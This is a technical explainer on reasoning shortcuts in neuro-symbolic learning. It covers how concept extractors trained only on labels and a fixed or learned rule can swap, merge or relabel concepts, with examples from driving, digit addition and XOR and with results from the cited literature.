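# Recovering concepts up to relabeling in neuro-symbolic learning, and when an unintended concept grounding is harmless

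## How a network learns concepts from labels and a rule

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, usually in the form of logical rules. Neural networks handle raw data such as photographs well, but they are not guaranteed to follow a written rule. A rule like "stop at a red light" applies to the statement "there is a red light", not to pixels. In a common design, the network therefore first extracts concepts, which are statements about the input that a person could read and check, and the rule then computes the answer from them.

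The symbol grounding problem is how to connect the symbols in the rule to things in the world. In this design, the network learns that connection during training. People write the rule and collect inputs with their correct answers, but they usually don't record which concepts each input contains. The network therefore has to learn the concepts from the answers alone, and it can learn the wrong ones while still getting every answer right. Some of these wrong groundings do little more than swap the concepts' names, while others lose a distinction that someone may later need.

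### One prediction, step by step

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2026 survey of the field by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, uses a standard driving example based on a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labeled with what the vehicle may do. The rule, reduced to two concepts, is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

An image x goes into the concept extractor, a neural network f. Suppose it returns a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". If the two are independent, each combination of concept values gets a probability by multiplication: 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.18 for both, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.08 for neither. The inference layer, written β, then applies the rule to each combination. The first three lead to "stop" and the last to "go", so the system gives "stop" a probability of 0.92 and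 the car stops. In general,

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x),

where c runs over all combinations of concept values, and p(y | c) is 1 if the rule assigns the label y to c and 0 if it does not.

Probabilistic-logic systems, of which DeepProbLog is perhaps the best known, compute this sum. Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead, and Abductive Learning works backwards during training, from the correct label to concept values that would produce it. These systems can give different results when the extractor is unsure, but they all return the label the rule assigns when the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concept values. Much of the theory studies this case because its results then don't depend on which system is used.

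### Training without concept labels

The rule stays fixed during training, so only the extractor's parameters change. Training adjusts them to raise the average log-probability of the correct labels, which is called maximum likelihood. Concept annotations are expensive, and most training sets in this field don't include them. The concepts are therefore latent variables, meaning that the model uses them in its computation but the data doesn't include their correct values.

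The resulting signal is weak. Let r be the probability of "red light" and p that of "pedestrian". The probability of "stop" is then 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), so raising either r or p raises it. At r = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the slopes are 0.8 for r and 0.1 for p, so a small increase in r raises the probability of "stop" eight times as much as the same increase in p. Training on an image labelled "stop" therefore mostly strengthens whichever concept the extractor already rates as more probable. The update is the same even if the photograph actually shows a pedestrian and no red light. Images labelled "go" lower both probabilities, but they contain neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so they don't help to tell the two apart.

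The names in the rule don't fix what the concepts mean either. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol called "pedestrian" means what the programmer uses it to mean. Here the name is attached to a network output, and training determines which inputs activate that output. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two handwritten digits. The programmer sets aside ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. After training, the symbols intended for the left digit may well track the right digit, and vice versa, because the sum is the same either way.

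### True concepts, reported concepts and the remapping

Calling a concept wrong requires a standard of what is right, so the theory assumes that every input has true concepts g. With the order (pedestrian, red light), a photograph of a pedestrian but no red light has g = (1, 0). The true concepts determine the label. Together with style, such as the weather or someone's handwriting, they also determine what the input looks like. The learner never sees g. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) states that its definitions include the intended mapping from network outputs to concepts purely for analysis.

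The extractor maps images to concepts. For analysis it is easier to have a function that starts from the true concepts, and Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define it as an average:

α(g) = the mean of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g.

We write α for the remapping. If the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian" with certainty for every photograph of a lone pedestrian, then α(1, 0) = (0, 1). If it does so for half of those photographs and gets the other half right, α(1, 0) is split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). In probabilistic-logic systems, every split remapping that still yields perfect labels is a weighted mixture of deterministic ones that do too, so it is enough to consider the deterministic ones. For the intended grounding, α is the identity, meaning that the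 extractor outputs the concepts actually present in the photograph.

This picture usually rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input determines the concepts, so a good enough extractor could recover g from the image without error. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van would violate this. The second is that the concepts determine the label, so the rule assigns exactly one label to each combination of concepts. A traffic rule that allowed either "go" or "stop" in the same situation would violate this. Marconato and colleagues take both assumptions to hold for the driving and digit-addition tasks, which seems reasonable for benchmarks but optimistic for real streets. When both hold and the rule is correct, a wrong concept can't be explained by noise or a vague rule.

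Write β* for the correct inference layer, the one the rule gives. A model then has perfect training labels exactly when

β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support,

where the support is the set of combinations of true concepts that occur in the training data. On the left is the label computed from what the model reports, and on the right the label that the true concepts call for. The condition compares labels only, so α(g) may differ from g as long as both lead to the same label. For combinations outside the support it imposes nothing at all.

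A reasoning shortcut is a remapping other than the identity that meets this condition. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) gave the original formal definition in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Under their definition, an extractor has a shortcut if it reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but its concepts do not match the true ones. They single out this case because better optimisation can, ideally, remove wrong concepts that lower the likelihood, but not those that leave it unchanged. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. The definition through α, used in the 2026 survey, is slightly broader because it also includes a model that reports every training combination correctly and is wrong only on a combination absent from training.

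The 2023 paper gives a small example in which the training data cover too few combinations of digits to determine the concepts. A digit-adding model is trained on only two kinds of sum, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. The model can fit these sums by reading every digit correctly, but it can also fit them by reading the image of a 0 as "1", the image of a 1 as "0" and the image of a 2 as "1", since 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 to the training data would rule out this second reading, because the model would then have to read the image of a 0 as "0", which would determine the other two digits.

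### Three groundings of one traffic rule

No amount of extra data does the same for the driving rule. The table compares three groundings on all four combinations, always in the order (pedestrian, red light). Under the intended grounding, each concept fires for its own object. Under the swapped one, "red light" fires for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Under the merged one, "red light" fires when either object is present, and "pedestrian" never fires.

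| True concepts | Correct label | Intended report | Swapped report | Merged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0): go | (0, 0): go | (0, 0): go |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1): stop | (1, 0): stop | (0, 1): stop |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0): stop | (0, 1): stop | (0, 1): stop |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1): stop | (1, 1): stop | (0, 1): stop |

Every entry has the correct label. Only four combinations exist, so label accuracy could not distinguish the three groundings even with millions of training images of every kind.

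The swapped and merged groundings are two of 26 shortcuts. Only the combination (0, 0) leads to "go", so a label-preserving remapping must send it to itself. Each of the three "stop" combinations can map to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, of which one is the identity and 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give the general count, in which M combinations that share a label multiply the total by M to the power M. Many of the 26 are contrived. One, for instance, gets lone pedestrians and lone red lights right and makes a mistake only when both appear. The swapped and merged groundings are simple enough to describe in a phrase, and they differ in a way that can't be seen from the labels.

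The swapped grounding is a relabeling, an invertible remapping. The model still distinguishes all four situations, so exchanging the two names makes every report correct. The merged grounding is a merger, which the literature also calls concept collapse. It gives the same report, (0, 1), for a lone red light, a lone pedestrian, and the two together, so no renaming can recover whether anybody was on the road. Either grounding would be dangerous in an ambulance allowed to pass red lights.

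### Identifiability, groups and orbits

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different distributions of the data, so that unlimited data would be enough to determine the true value. Here the quantity is the concept extractor, and the data are images with labels. The extractor is identifiable if only the true one reaches maximum likelihood, which is not the case under the traffic rule. Identifiability depends on the rule, the support, and the functions the extractor can represent. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the last of these with two yes/no concepts and a label that says whether they differ. An extractor free to compute both concepts jointly has 15 deterministic shortcuts. If it must compute each concept from its own part of the input, the only remaining shortcut is the one that flips both values. The concepts are then identifiable up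 to a relabeling, meaning that the data and the rule determine them except for a choice among a stated set of relabelings. Here the set contains two relabelings, one that leaves both values unchanged and one that flips both.

Such sets of relabelings often form a group of permutations. A permutation of a finite set sends each element to an element of the same set, with no two sent to the same place. A group of permutations is a collection that contains the identity (the permutation that changes nothing), the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The smallest group with more than the identity consists of the identity and a swap of two elements. Doing the swap twice gives the identity, so the swap is its own inverse and the two permutations form a group.

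Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, apply this group to two people, each of whom may or may not smoke. Swapping the people leaves "nobody smokes" and "everybody smokes" unchanged, and exchanges "only the first smokes" with "only the second smokes". The orbit of a situation is the set of situations that the group can turn it into, so there are three orbits, two with one member and one with two. If "pedestrian" and "red light" replace the two people, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each form their own orbit, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) share one. The orbits depend on the choice of group. A larger group containing every rearrangement of the three "stop" combinations would put all three in a single orbit.

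Swapping the two concepts also never changes the output of the traffic rule. Such a relabeling is called a symmetry, or automorphism, of the rule. Some papers permute the concepts themselves, as in this swap, while Takemura and colleagues permute the values that a concept can take. For example, if a model reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, the sum of a 1 and a 2 is still 3. The merged grounding cannot belong to a group of either kind of permutation because it has no inverse.

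Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, explains that treating two shortcuts as one when they differ only by a symmetry is appealing because they are "the same failure wearing two labels". But the swapped grounding differs by a symmetry from the intended grounding, which is not a failure. By the same reasoning, the swapped grounding would be correct except that its names are switched, and whether that is good enough depends on how the names will be used.

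## What high label accuracy shows about the concepts

Labelled test images show whether a trained model's labels are right. High accuracy on them is weaker evidence that the model's concepts mean what their names say. How much weaker depends on the rule, on which combinations of concepts occur in the data, and on how much freedom the extractor has.

If the extractor reports the true concepts, a correct rule produces the correct label. When the extractor is unsure, the probability of the correct label is the sum of the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to it. The true combination is one of them, so the correct label gets at least as much probability as the true concepts do. However, a correct label does not guarantee that the extractor found the true concepts, because other combinations can lead to the same label.

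### Why more data does not settle it

Suppose β* gives the same label to two different concept vectors, c and c′, and both occur in the training data. Let f* be the extractor that outputs the true concepts of every image, and let f be the same extractor with c and c′ swapped in its output. Since β*(c) = β*(c′), both extractors lead to the same label on every image, and any dataset has the same likelihood under f as under f*. No extractor can reach a higher likelihood than f*, so f also maximizes the likelihood.

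Marconato and colleagues state this non-identifiability result for unlimited data, so a larger training set doesn't help. A held-out test set doesn't help either, because the two extractors also agree on its labels. The argument also covers mergers, where f sends both c and c′ to c′ and the labels again stay the same.

Most rules meet the condition because there are more concept combinations than labels. Two digits form 100 ordered pairs but only 19 sums. The full BDD-OIA driving task has 21 yes/no concepts, which make about two million combinations, and four yes/no actions, which make at most 16. The proof assumes that the extractor is flexible enough to confuse exactly those combinations that the proof requires. This is realistic for a large network that sees the whole image, but a developer can restrict the network, and under some restrictions the conclusion no longer holds.

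### How wrong the concepts can be

Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about how wrong the concepts can be when the labels are perfect. Label risk is the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label of image x, and concept risk is the average of −log p(g | x), where g is the true concept vector. Both are zero for a perfect model. As Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem, some extractor has zero label risk while its concept risk grows without bound.

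The theorem applies whenever at least one label in the data allows more than one combination of concepts. To check this, Yang and colleagues count how many combinations each label excludes and average that number over the labels in the data. They call this average the knowledge complexity. If there are |C| combinations in all, the average reaches its maximum of |C| − 1 when every label allows exactly one combination, and the theorem applies at any lower value. Under the two-concept traffic rule, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes only one. If half the images carry each label, the knowledge complexity is 2, and the theorem applies because 2 is less than 3.

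The infinity can arise from a single photograph. Suppose the photograph contains a pedestrian and no red light, and the extractor gives the true combination (1, 0) probability ε and the wrong combination (0, 1) probability 1 − ε. Both combinations lead to "stop", so "stop" has probability 1 and the label loss is zero for every ε. The concept loss is −log ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches zero. With natural logarithms, it is 4.6 when ε is one in a hundred and 13.8 when ε is one in a million.

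The concept error can grow without bound partly because it is measured with a logarithm, which penalises confident mistakes without limit. The percentage of wrong concepts can't exceed 100%, but it can reach it. For example, when the label is whether two yes/no values differ (XOR), the shortcut that flips both values gets every one of them wrong.

Both results show that a model can get a perfect score with badly wrong concepts, but they leave open whether training actually produces such a model.

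### When label accuracy is enough

There is an exception for inputs that consist of several objects of the same kind, such as a row of handwritten digits, when one shared extractor reads each of the k objects separately. Wang and colleagues (2023), whose work Marconato and colleagues also summarise, studied this setting and found a simple condition on the rule. For any two different values c and c′, the repeated vectors (c, …, c) and (c′, …, c′) must have different labels. They call such a rule k-unambiguous.

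The condition excludes every deterministic shortcut if the repeated vectors (c, …, c) occur in the data. A shared extractor that maps c to a(c) maps (c, …, c) to (a(c), …, a(c)). The predicted label is correct only if both vectors have the same label, which under the condition requires a(c) = c. Adding two digits satisfies the condition because c + c is different for every c. XOR does not, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. The parity of a sum of two digits also fails, because a digit added to itself is always even, so all ten repeated pairs have the same label.

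Real extractors make some mistakes, so Wang and colleagues also bounded the error. As the share of wrong labels R goes to zero, the share of wrong concepts is at most of the order of R^(1/k). To see why, let p be the share of objects whose true value is c, and q the share of those that the extractor classifies as c′. If the objects are drawn independently, the probability that all k have the value c and are classified as c′ is (pq)^k. The label is then wrong, so (pq)^k ≤ R and pq ≤ R^(1/k). Summing this bound over all pairs of values bounds the total concept error.

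This guarantee is weak in practice. Ten digits make 90 such pairs, so the crude argument above puts a factor of 90 in front of the root, and even a label error of 1% gives no useful bound. Wang and colleagues also derive the number of training examples that guarantees a concept error of ε, which grows roughly as 1/ε^k. With two objects, halving the error takes about four times as many examples, and with four objects it takes about sixteen times as many. Trained models can do much better than this worst case. An extractor that misreads only one of the two digits already gets the sum wrong, so digit errors show up in the labels quickly.

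The guarantee also depends on what the training set covers, because the argument relies on examples with repeated digits. Without them, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the rule of addition is unchanged and still meets the condition.

In between, the labels can determine some concepts and leave others open. One small benchmark uses only the digits 0 to 4 and only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Since 0 + 0 = 0, an extractor with perfect label accuracy must read 0 correctly, and then 0 + 1 = 1 determines 1. But it can read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. If the four sums are equally common, half the images show a 0 or a 1, so perfect label accuracy guarantees that at least half of the digits are right. The guarantee can't be higher, because both wrong readings get every 2, 3 and 4 wrong. He and Li (2025) proved a general version of this idea, in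 which the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the possible solutions disagree.

### What trained models do

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) scored label and concept predictions separately on four tasks. They trained every model on labels alone, with five random seeds. Only DeepProbLog received the correct rule, so it is the model that fits the setting here. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

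| Task | Concepts | Label | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | two handwritten digits | their sum | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MNIST-SumParity | two handwritten digits | whether the sum is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Clevr | shape, colour, material and size of two to four objects | one of three classes | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 facts about a dashcam image | which of four actions to take | 0.69 | 0.44 |

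The two digit tasks make the cleanest comparison because only the rule differs. Both use the same kind of images and the same 42,000 training pairs, apply one extractor to each digit, and cover all 100 digit pairs. The extractor learns the concepts almost perfectly with addition, which meets the condition on repeated values, but not with parity, even though parity has a slightly higher label score.

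Relabeling is a poor explanation of the 0.43 concept score, because Bortolotti and colleagues match the reported concepts one-to-one to the annotations before scoring. Their appendix describes this step for all models, without an exception for DeepProbLog. On the parity task, any relabeling by the shared extractor is a permutation of the ten digits, which the matching is meant to undo. The model must therefore have merged digits or read them inconsistently.

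An extractor that learns only parity would report one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Even with the best choice of names, it would be right for only one even digit and one odd digit. Those two would each get an F1 of 1/3 and the other eight would get 0, for an average of 0.07. On the same task, two of the models that learn the rule along with the concepts scored exactly 0.07, with label scores of 0.94 and 0.99. They appear to have learned only what the label requires. DeepProbLog kept more distinctions between digits but got only about half of the digits right.

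Under the Clevr rules, a model can classify every scene correctly without telling green from purple. An image belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, to the second if it contains a small metal cube and a small sphere, and to the third if it contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. Objects come in eight colours, but only blue and yellow appear in the rules.

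The matching is less conclusive for Clevr and BDD-OIA. A relabeling could scramble whole combinations, for example by swapping only "red cube" and "blue sphere", and matching one concept or value at a time can't undo that. The paper's collapse score, which rises as a model merges combinations, was 0.57 on Clevr and 0.88 on BDD-OIA, so merging probably accounts for much of the concept error. BDD-OIA is also weaker evidence because DeepProbLog had not solved the task. Its label score was only 0.69, so some of its concept errors may be ordinary mistakes that better training would remove.

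### Measurements from 2026

Recent work increasingly treats concept accuracy as a separate result. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses digit accuracy as its main metric because it measures concept learning directly. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes shortcuts as "invisible at the label level".

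*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy. Without concept annotations, DeepProbLog gave the correct sum for 72% of test pairs on the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark, but read both digits correctly for only 13%. The rule is ordinary addition, but the training data contain only eight digit pairs: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. No digit is paired with itself, so the guarantee for addition doesn't apply.

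The gap between 72% and 13% is hard to interpret because the paper describes no matching step. Each of the eight sums pairs a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more. An extractor could read every small digit as five too high and every large digit as five too low, so that 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1. All eight sums would still be correct, but without matching, this pure relabeling would score zero on the digits. Relabeling of this kind may explain some of the gap. The model also got 28% of the sums wrong, so it had other problems too.

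The same difficulty arises with Visual Sudoku, where a model sees a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits and decides whether it is valid. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* reports that an earlier training method classified 76% of boards correctly but only 32% of digits, and attributes the low digit score to unresolved permutations of the digits. Permutations could explain that score, because a board is valid if no digit repeats in a row, column or block, whatever the four digits are called. A model that permuted the names at random would get 25% of digits right on average. But it would also classify every board correctly if it made no other errors, so the model that scored 76% must also have confused some digits with one another.

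Comparing the two percentages directly can also mislead in the opposite direction. When the paper's own method received one labelled image of each digit, it read 99% of digits correctly but classified only 90% of boards correctly. A board has 16 digits, so even rare misreadings affect a larger share of boards than of digits.

### What a shortcut leaves intact

By definition, a reasoning shortcut does not lower label accuracy on the kind of data the model was trained on. Marconato and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect compliance with the rule either, because the label still follows from the reported concepts. For instance, when the car with the merged grounding meets a pedestrian, it reports a red light and stops, as the rule requires for a red light.

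This kind of compliance means only that the label follows from the concepts the model predicts, which may not match what is on the street. On familiar data the mismatch doesn't matter, because the true concepts call for the same label. On a combination of concepts missing from the training data, the model can apply the rule correctly to the wrong concepts and break the law.

A shortcut does no harm if people only need correct labels on familiar inputs. A program that only decides whether the sum of two digits is odd doesn't need to tell a 3 from a 7. The car's merged grounding starts to matter when an engineer uses "red light" in another rule, or when a passenger asks why the car stopped.

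## Definitions of recovery, from exact match to match up to relabeling

The car with the swapped grounding always makes the right decision, but two of its concepts have each other's names. It has recovered the intended concepts under some definitions in the literature but not others.

### Correct everywhere, or only on the support

The strictest definition requires α(g) = g for every combination of true concepts, including combinations that never occur in training. A weaker definition requires this only on the support. Marconato and colleagues use both. They call a model that predicts labels perfectly but concepts wrongly on familiar inputs a "shortcut predictor". Their reasoning shortcuts also include remappings that are wrong only outside the support.

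Suppose no training photograph shows a pedestrian and a red light together. The labels then don't constrain α(1, 1), which can be any of the four combinations. This gives four remappings that are correct on the support, but only one is correct everywhere. Two of the others miss one of the two objects, and the car still stops, while the last misses both, and the car drives on.

A real network doesn't pick α(1, 1) at random. If it has learned to detect pedestrians and red lights separately, it will probably report both when they appear together, but perfect training labels don't guarantee this. If the extractor can compute any function, perfect labels can guarantee that it meets the strict definition only when the training data include every combination, in which case the two definitions coincide.

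### Correct up to order and names

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) study models that learn the inference layer together with the concept extractor. These models have no written rule that assigns names to the concept outputs, so requiring α to be the identity would make little sense. The paper's definition instead allows the concepts to be reordered and each concept's values to be renamed, provided that the inference layer reverses both changes.

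Let there be k concepts. A model has the intended semantics if there is a permutation π of the k positions, and an invertible function ψ_i for each position i, such that

α(g) = ψ(P_π g) and β(c) = β*(P_π⁻¹ ψ⁻¹(c)).

Here P_π reorders the concepts according to π, and ψ applies ψ_i to the value in position i. A yes/no concept has two invertible functions, one that leaves the value unchanged and one that negates it. A digit has 10!, or about 3.6 million, one for each way of renaming the ten digits.

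Putting the two formulas together shows that the changes cancel:

β(α(g)) = β*(P_π⁻¹ ψ⁻¹ ψ P_π g) = β*(P_π⁻¹ P_π g) = β*(g).

The label is therefore correct for every g, including combinations that never occurred in training. In this respect the definition is stricter than requiring correct labels only on the support, even though it allows the concepts to be relabeled.

For example, suppose a driving model's first output is 1 when there is no red light, and its second output is 1 when there is a pedestrian. If the true concepts are ordered (pedestrian, red light), then α(p, r) = (1 − r, p), which swaps the two concepts and negates the red light. The matching inference layer is β(c₁, c₂) = β*(c₂, 1 − c₁), or "stop if the second output is 1 or the first is 0". For a lone red light, g = (0, 1), the extractor outputs (0, 0). The inference layer turns this back into (0, 1), and the car stops.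 Anyone who knows what the two outputs mean can read this model as easily as one with the intended grounding.

The definition excludes every merger, because a merger has no inverse. It also excludes relabelings that mix concepts. For example, given two bits g₁ and g₂, an extractor might output whether they differ as its first concept and g₁ as its second. This loses no information, because the two outputs determine g₂. But the first output depends on both bits, so neither bit's name fits it. Bortolotti and colleagues require each learned concept to correspond to one true concept, a property they call disentanglement.

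Even so, the definition permits many pairs (α, β). Their number is the number of ways to exchange concepts that have equally many values, times the number of ways to rename the values of each concept. For two yes/no concepts this gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairs, and for two digits it gives 2 × (10!)², about 26 trillion. Concepts with different numbers of values can't be exchanged, so an object's size, which has two values, can't take the position of its colour, which has eight.

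### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A model that learns its inference layer has more ways to fail than a model with a fixed rule. Bortolotti and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a pair (α, β) that reaches maximum likelihood but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts alone may be wrong, as in an ordinary shortcut. The inference layer alone may be wrong, on combinations missing from training, or both may be wrong with errors that offset each other.

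Their example of the last case is a model that learns to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even), but never (even, odd). The extractor can output 0 for any even digit and 1 for any odd one, and the inference layer can subtract the second output from the first. This gives 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1, which are all correct. On an (even, odd) pair, the model returns 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a valid label.

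To test this, they trained a concept bottleneck model, which combines a concept extractor with a simple learned inference layer, on these three kinds of pairs. Its label F1 was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on (even, odd) pairs. Full concept supervision raised the (even, odd) score only to 0.40. Training the inference layer on true digits with their correct labels, without concept supervision, left it at 0.01. With both kinds of supervision, it reached 0.97. In this experiment, supervising only the concept extractor or only the inference layer was not enough to make the model work on new pairs.

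There can also be far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. On a parity task scaled down to a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when the model learns the inference layer. The second number exaggerates the difference because an extractor that merges digits never produces some of the possible reports, and each way the inference layer can label those unused reports counts as a separate joint shortcut. If inference layers that differ only on unused reports are counted as one, about 130 joint shortcuts remain.

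### When maximum likelihood is enough

The counts cover only deterministic pairs, in which the extractor maps each combination of true concepts to a single report and the inference layer maps each report to a single label. A trained network can also spread its probability over several reports. The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues also covers such networks. It assumes, as before, that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. If the task also has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended semantics, provided that its inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

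Extremality requires the prediction to become less certain when the extractor splits its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different labels. Suppose the extractor gives combination c probability λ and combination c′ probability 1 − λ, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of the inference layer's top label must then be lower than the higher of the two top-label probabilities it gives for c alone and for c′ alone.

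Probabilistic-logic systems satisfy this condition. If the extractor gives "red light only" a probability of 0.7 and "neither" 0.3, such a system gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, whereas it would give "stop" 1 if the extractor gave "red light only" 1. An inference layer that used only the most probable combination would violate the condition, because "stop" would get probability 1 in both cases. With such a layer, an extractor could put 30% of its probability on the wrong combination for every image and still fit every label perfectly.

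The proof treats an uncertain extractor as a weighted mixture of deterministic remappings. If only one remapping fits the labels, any mixture that includes another puts some weight on a combination with the wrong label for at least one training input. By extremality, the correct label then gets a probability below 1, so the likelihood isn't at its maximum. Marconato and colleagues state a stricter version of this result for a fixed rule, where the extractor must report the true concepts themselves if there are no deterministic shortcuts.

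The harder condition to meet, that there are no joint shortcuts, always fails when there are two or more concepts and the extractor can compute any function. Any invertible α fits the labels if the model learns β(c) = β*(α⁻¹(c)), even when α mixes concepts. Two bits have 4! = 24 invertible remappings, and the definition permits only 8. Training on additional tasks doesn't rule out the other 16. Bortolotti and colleagues find in their appendix that every invertible remapping fits even when the labels together distinguish every combination of concepts.

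Restricting the extractor can remove these remappings. In digit addition, suppose we apply one shared extractor a to each digit separately. If a mapped two different digits c and c′ to the same output, the pairs (c, c) and (c′, c′) would also have the same output, and no inference layer could assign them their different sums. So a must be a permutation of the ten digits. The 100 training pairs then determine the whole inference layer, and every solution has the intended semantics. The condition on repeated digits that makes addition safe with a fixed rule therefore also works when the model must learn the addition rule, but it then determines the digits only up to relabeling.

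In the experiments, a concept bottleneck model trained on addition reached a concept F1 of 0.99 after matching, and its inference layer scored 1.00 on the annotated digits. These scores depended on a small extra training term that encourages the model to use all concept values. Without it, the label F1 was still 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the inference-layer score to 0.37. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns maximum likelihood rather than high accuracy. The average log loss was 0.26 without the extra term and 0.11 with it. The theorem also applies only approximately to concept bottleneck models, because their usual output function, the softmax, never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. Bortolotti and colleagues tested extremality on one of these models and found that it held for 95% of the relevant pairs of combinations, with tiny violations in the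 rest.

### Named and anonymous concepts

The right definition depends on when the concepts get their names. Without a written rule or concept annotations, the learned concepts are anonymous. The model has an output 1 and an output 2, and somebody works out what each one means after training. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if the concepts are disentangled, matching the outputs to annotated examples recovers the correspondence exactly. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily hard to recover. Nobody relies on the names before they are assigned, so it doesn't matter which output detects pedestrians, and match up to relabeling is the sensible definition for anonymous concepts.

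Named concepts get their meaning from the rule's vocabulary before training starts. For example, an engineer who writes "stop at a red light" has decided what the output called "red light" should detect. That output may also feed a display or someone else's rule. As Marconato and colleagues note, people are likely to assume the names are correct, as they would in ordinary logic programming. The strict definition therefore suits named concepts, unless someone checks and corrects the names after training.

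Fixing the rule also changes which relabelings are possible. A learned inference layer can absorb any reordering of the concepts and any renaming of their values. A fixed inference layer can't adapt, so when every combination occurs in training, a relabeling fits the labels only if

β*(ψ(P_π g)) = β*(g) for every g,

which makes it a symmetry of the rule. The driving model with the negated red-light output fails this test. It reports (0, 0) for a lone red light, and the original rule turns that into "go". Training with the rule fixed would penalise this mistake.

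Read literally, the definition of intended semantics counts the swapped car as having recovered the concepts, because the swap is a symmetry of the traffic rule. If π exchanges the two positions and ψ changes nothing, the required inference layer is β*(P_π⁻¹ c), which equals β*(c), the layer the car already has. Under the strict definition, the same car has a reasoning shortcut.

For a car with named concepts, exact match is the more useful test. A fixed rule excludes many relabelings, but those that remain are more dangerous because people already rely on the names. A match up to relabeling is still informative, because it means that correcting two names would repair the car.

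### XOR on two bits

In the XOR rule, the true concepts are two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. A remapping assigns one of four reports to each of the four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. To preserve the label, a remapping must send 00 and 11, which have label 0, to 00 or 11, and it must send 01 and 10, which have label 1, to 01 or 10. Each combination has two options, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings preserve the label.

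The table shows all 16. The row gives the reports for 00 and 11, and the column gives those for 01 and 10.

| | 01 and 10 unchanged | 01 and 10 exchanged | both reported as 01 | both reported as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00 and 11 unchanged** | identity | positions exchanged | merger | merger |
| **00 and 11 exchanged** | both bits flipped and positions exchanged | both bits flipped | merger | merger |
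| **both reported as 00** | merger | merger | merger | merger |
| **both reported as 11** | merger | merger | merger | merger |

Four of the remappings are relabelings and twelve are mergers. Eight of the mergers lose one distinction, either between 00 and 11 or between 01 and 10. The other four, in the bottom right corner, lose both distinctions, so their reports contain no more information than the label.

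All four relabelings have the form ψ(P_π g). The definition allows eight relabelings for two bits, and the other four flip exactly one bit, with or without swapping the positions. Flipping one bit reverses every XOR label, so these four can't fit the fixed rule. A model that learns its inference layer can still use them by learning "the bits are equal" instead of "the bits differ".

A learned inference layer also adds many joint shortcuts. There are 16 ways to assign a label of 0 or 1 to the four reports, and therefore 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of a remapping and an inference layer. Of these, 168 give the correct label for every combination. Eight have the intended semantics, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts. In 144 of them the extractor merges combinations. In the other 16 it keeps all the information but mixes the two bits, so that one output is the label or its opposite. One of these 16 uses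 the earlier extractor, which reports whether the bits differ and then g₁, so the inference layer only has to copy the first output.

If the extractor now reads each bit separately with one shared function a, there are only four possible functions: leave the bit alone, flip it, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two make the two reports equal for every input, so XOR always returns 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. Only the identity and the flip of both bits remain. The extractor can no longer swap the positions, because the first report depends only on the first image. This restriction would be harder to apply in the car example, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same photograph and someone would first have to locate them.

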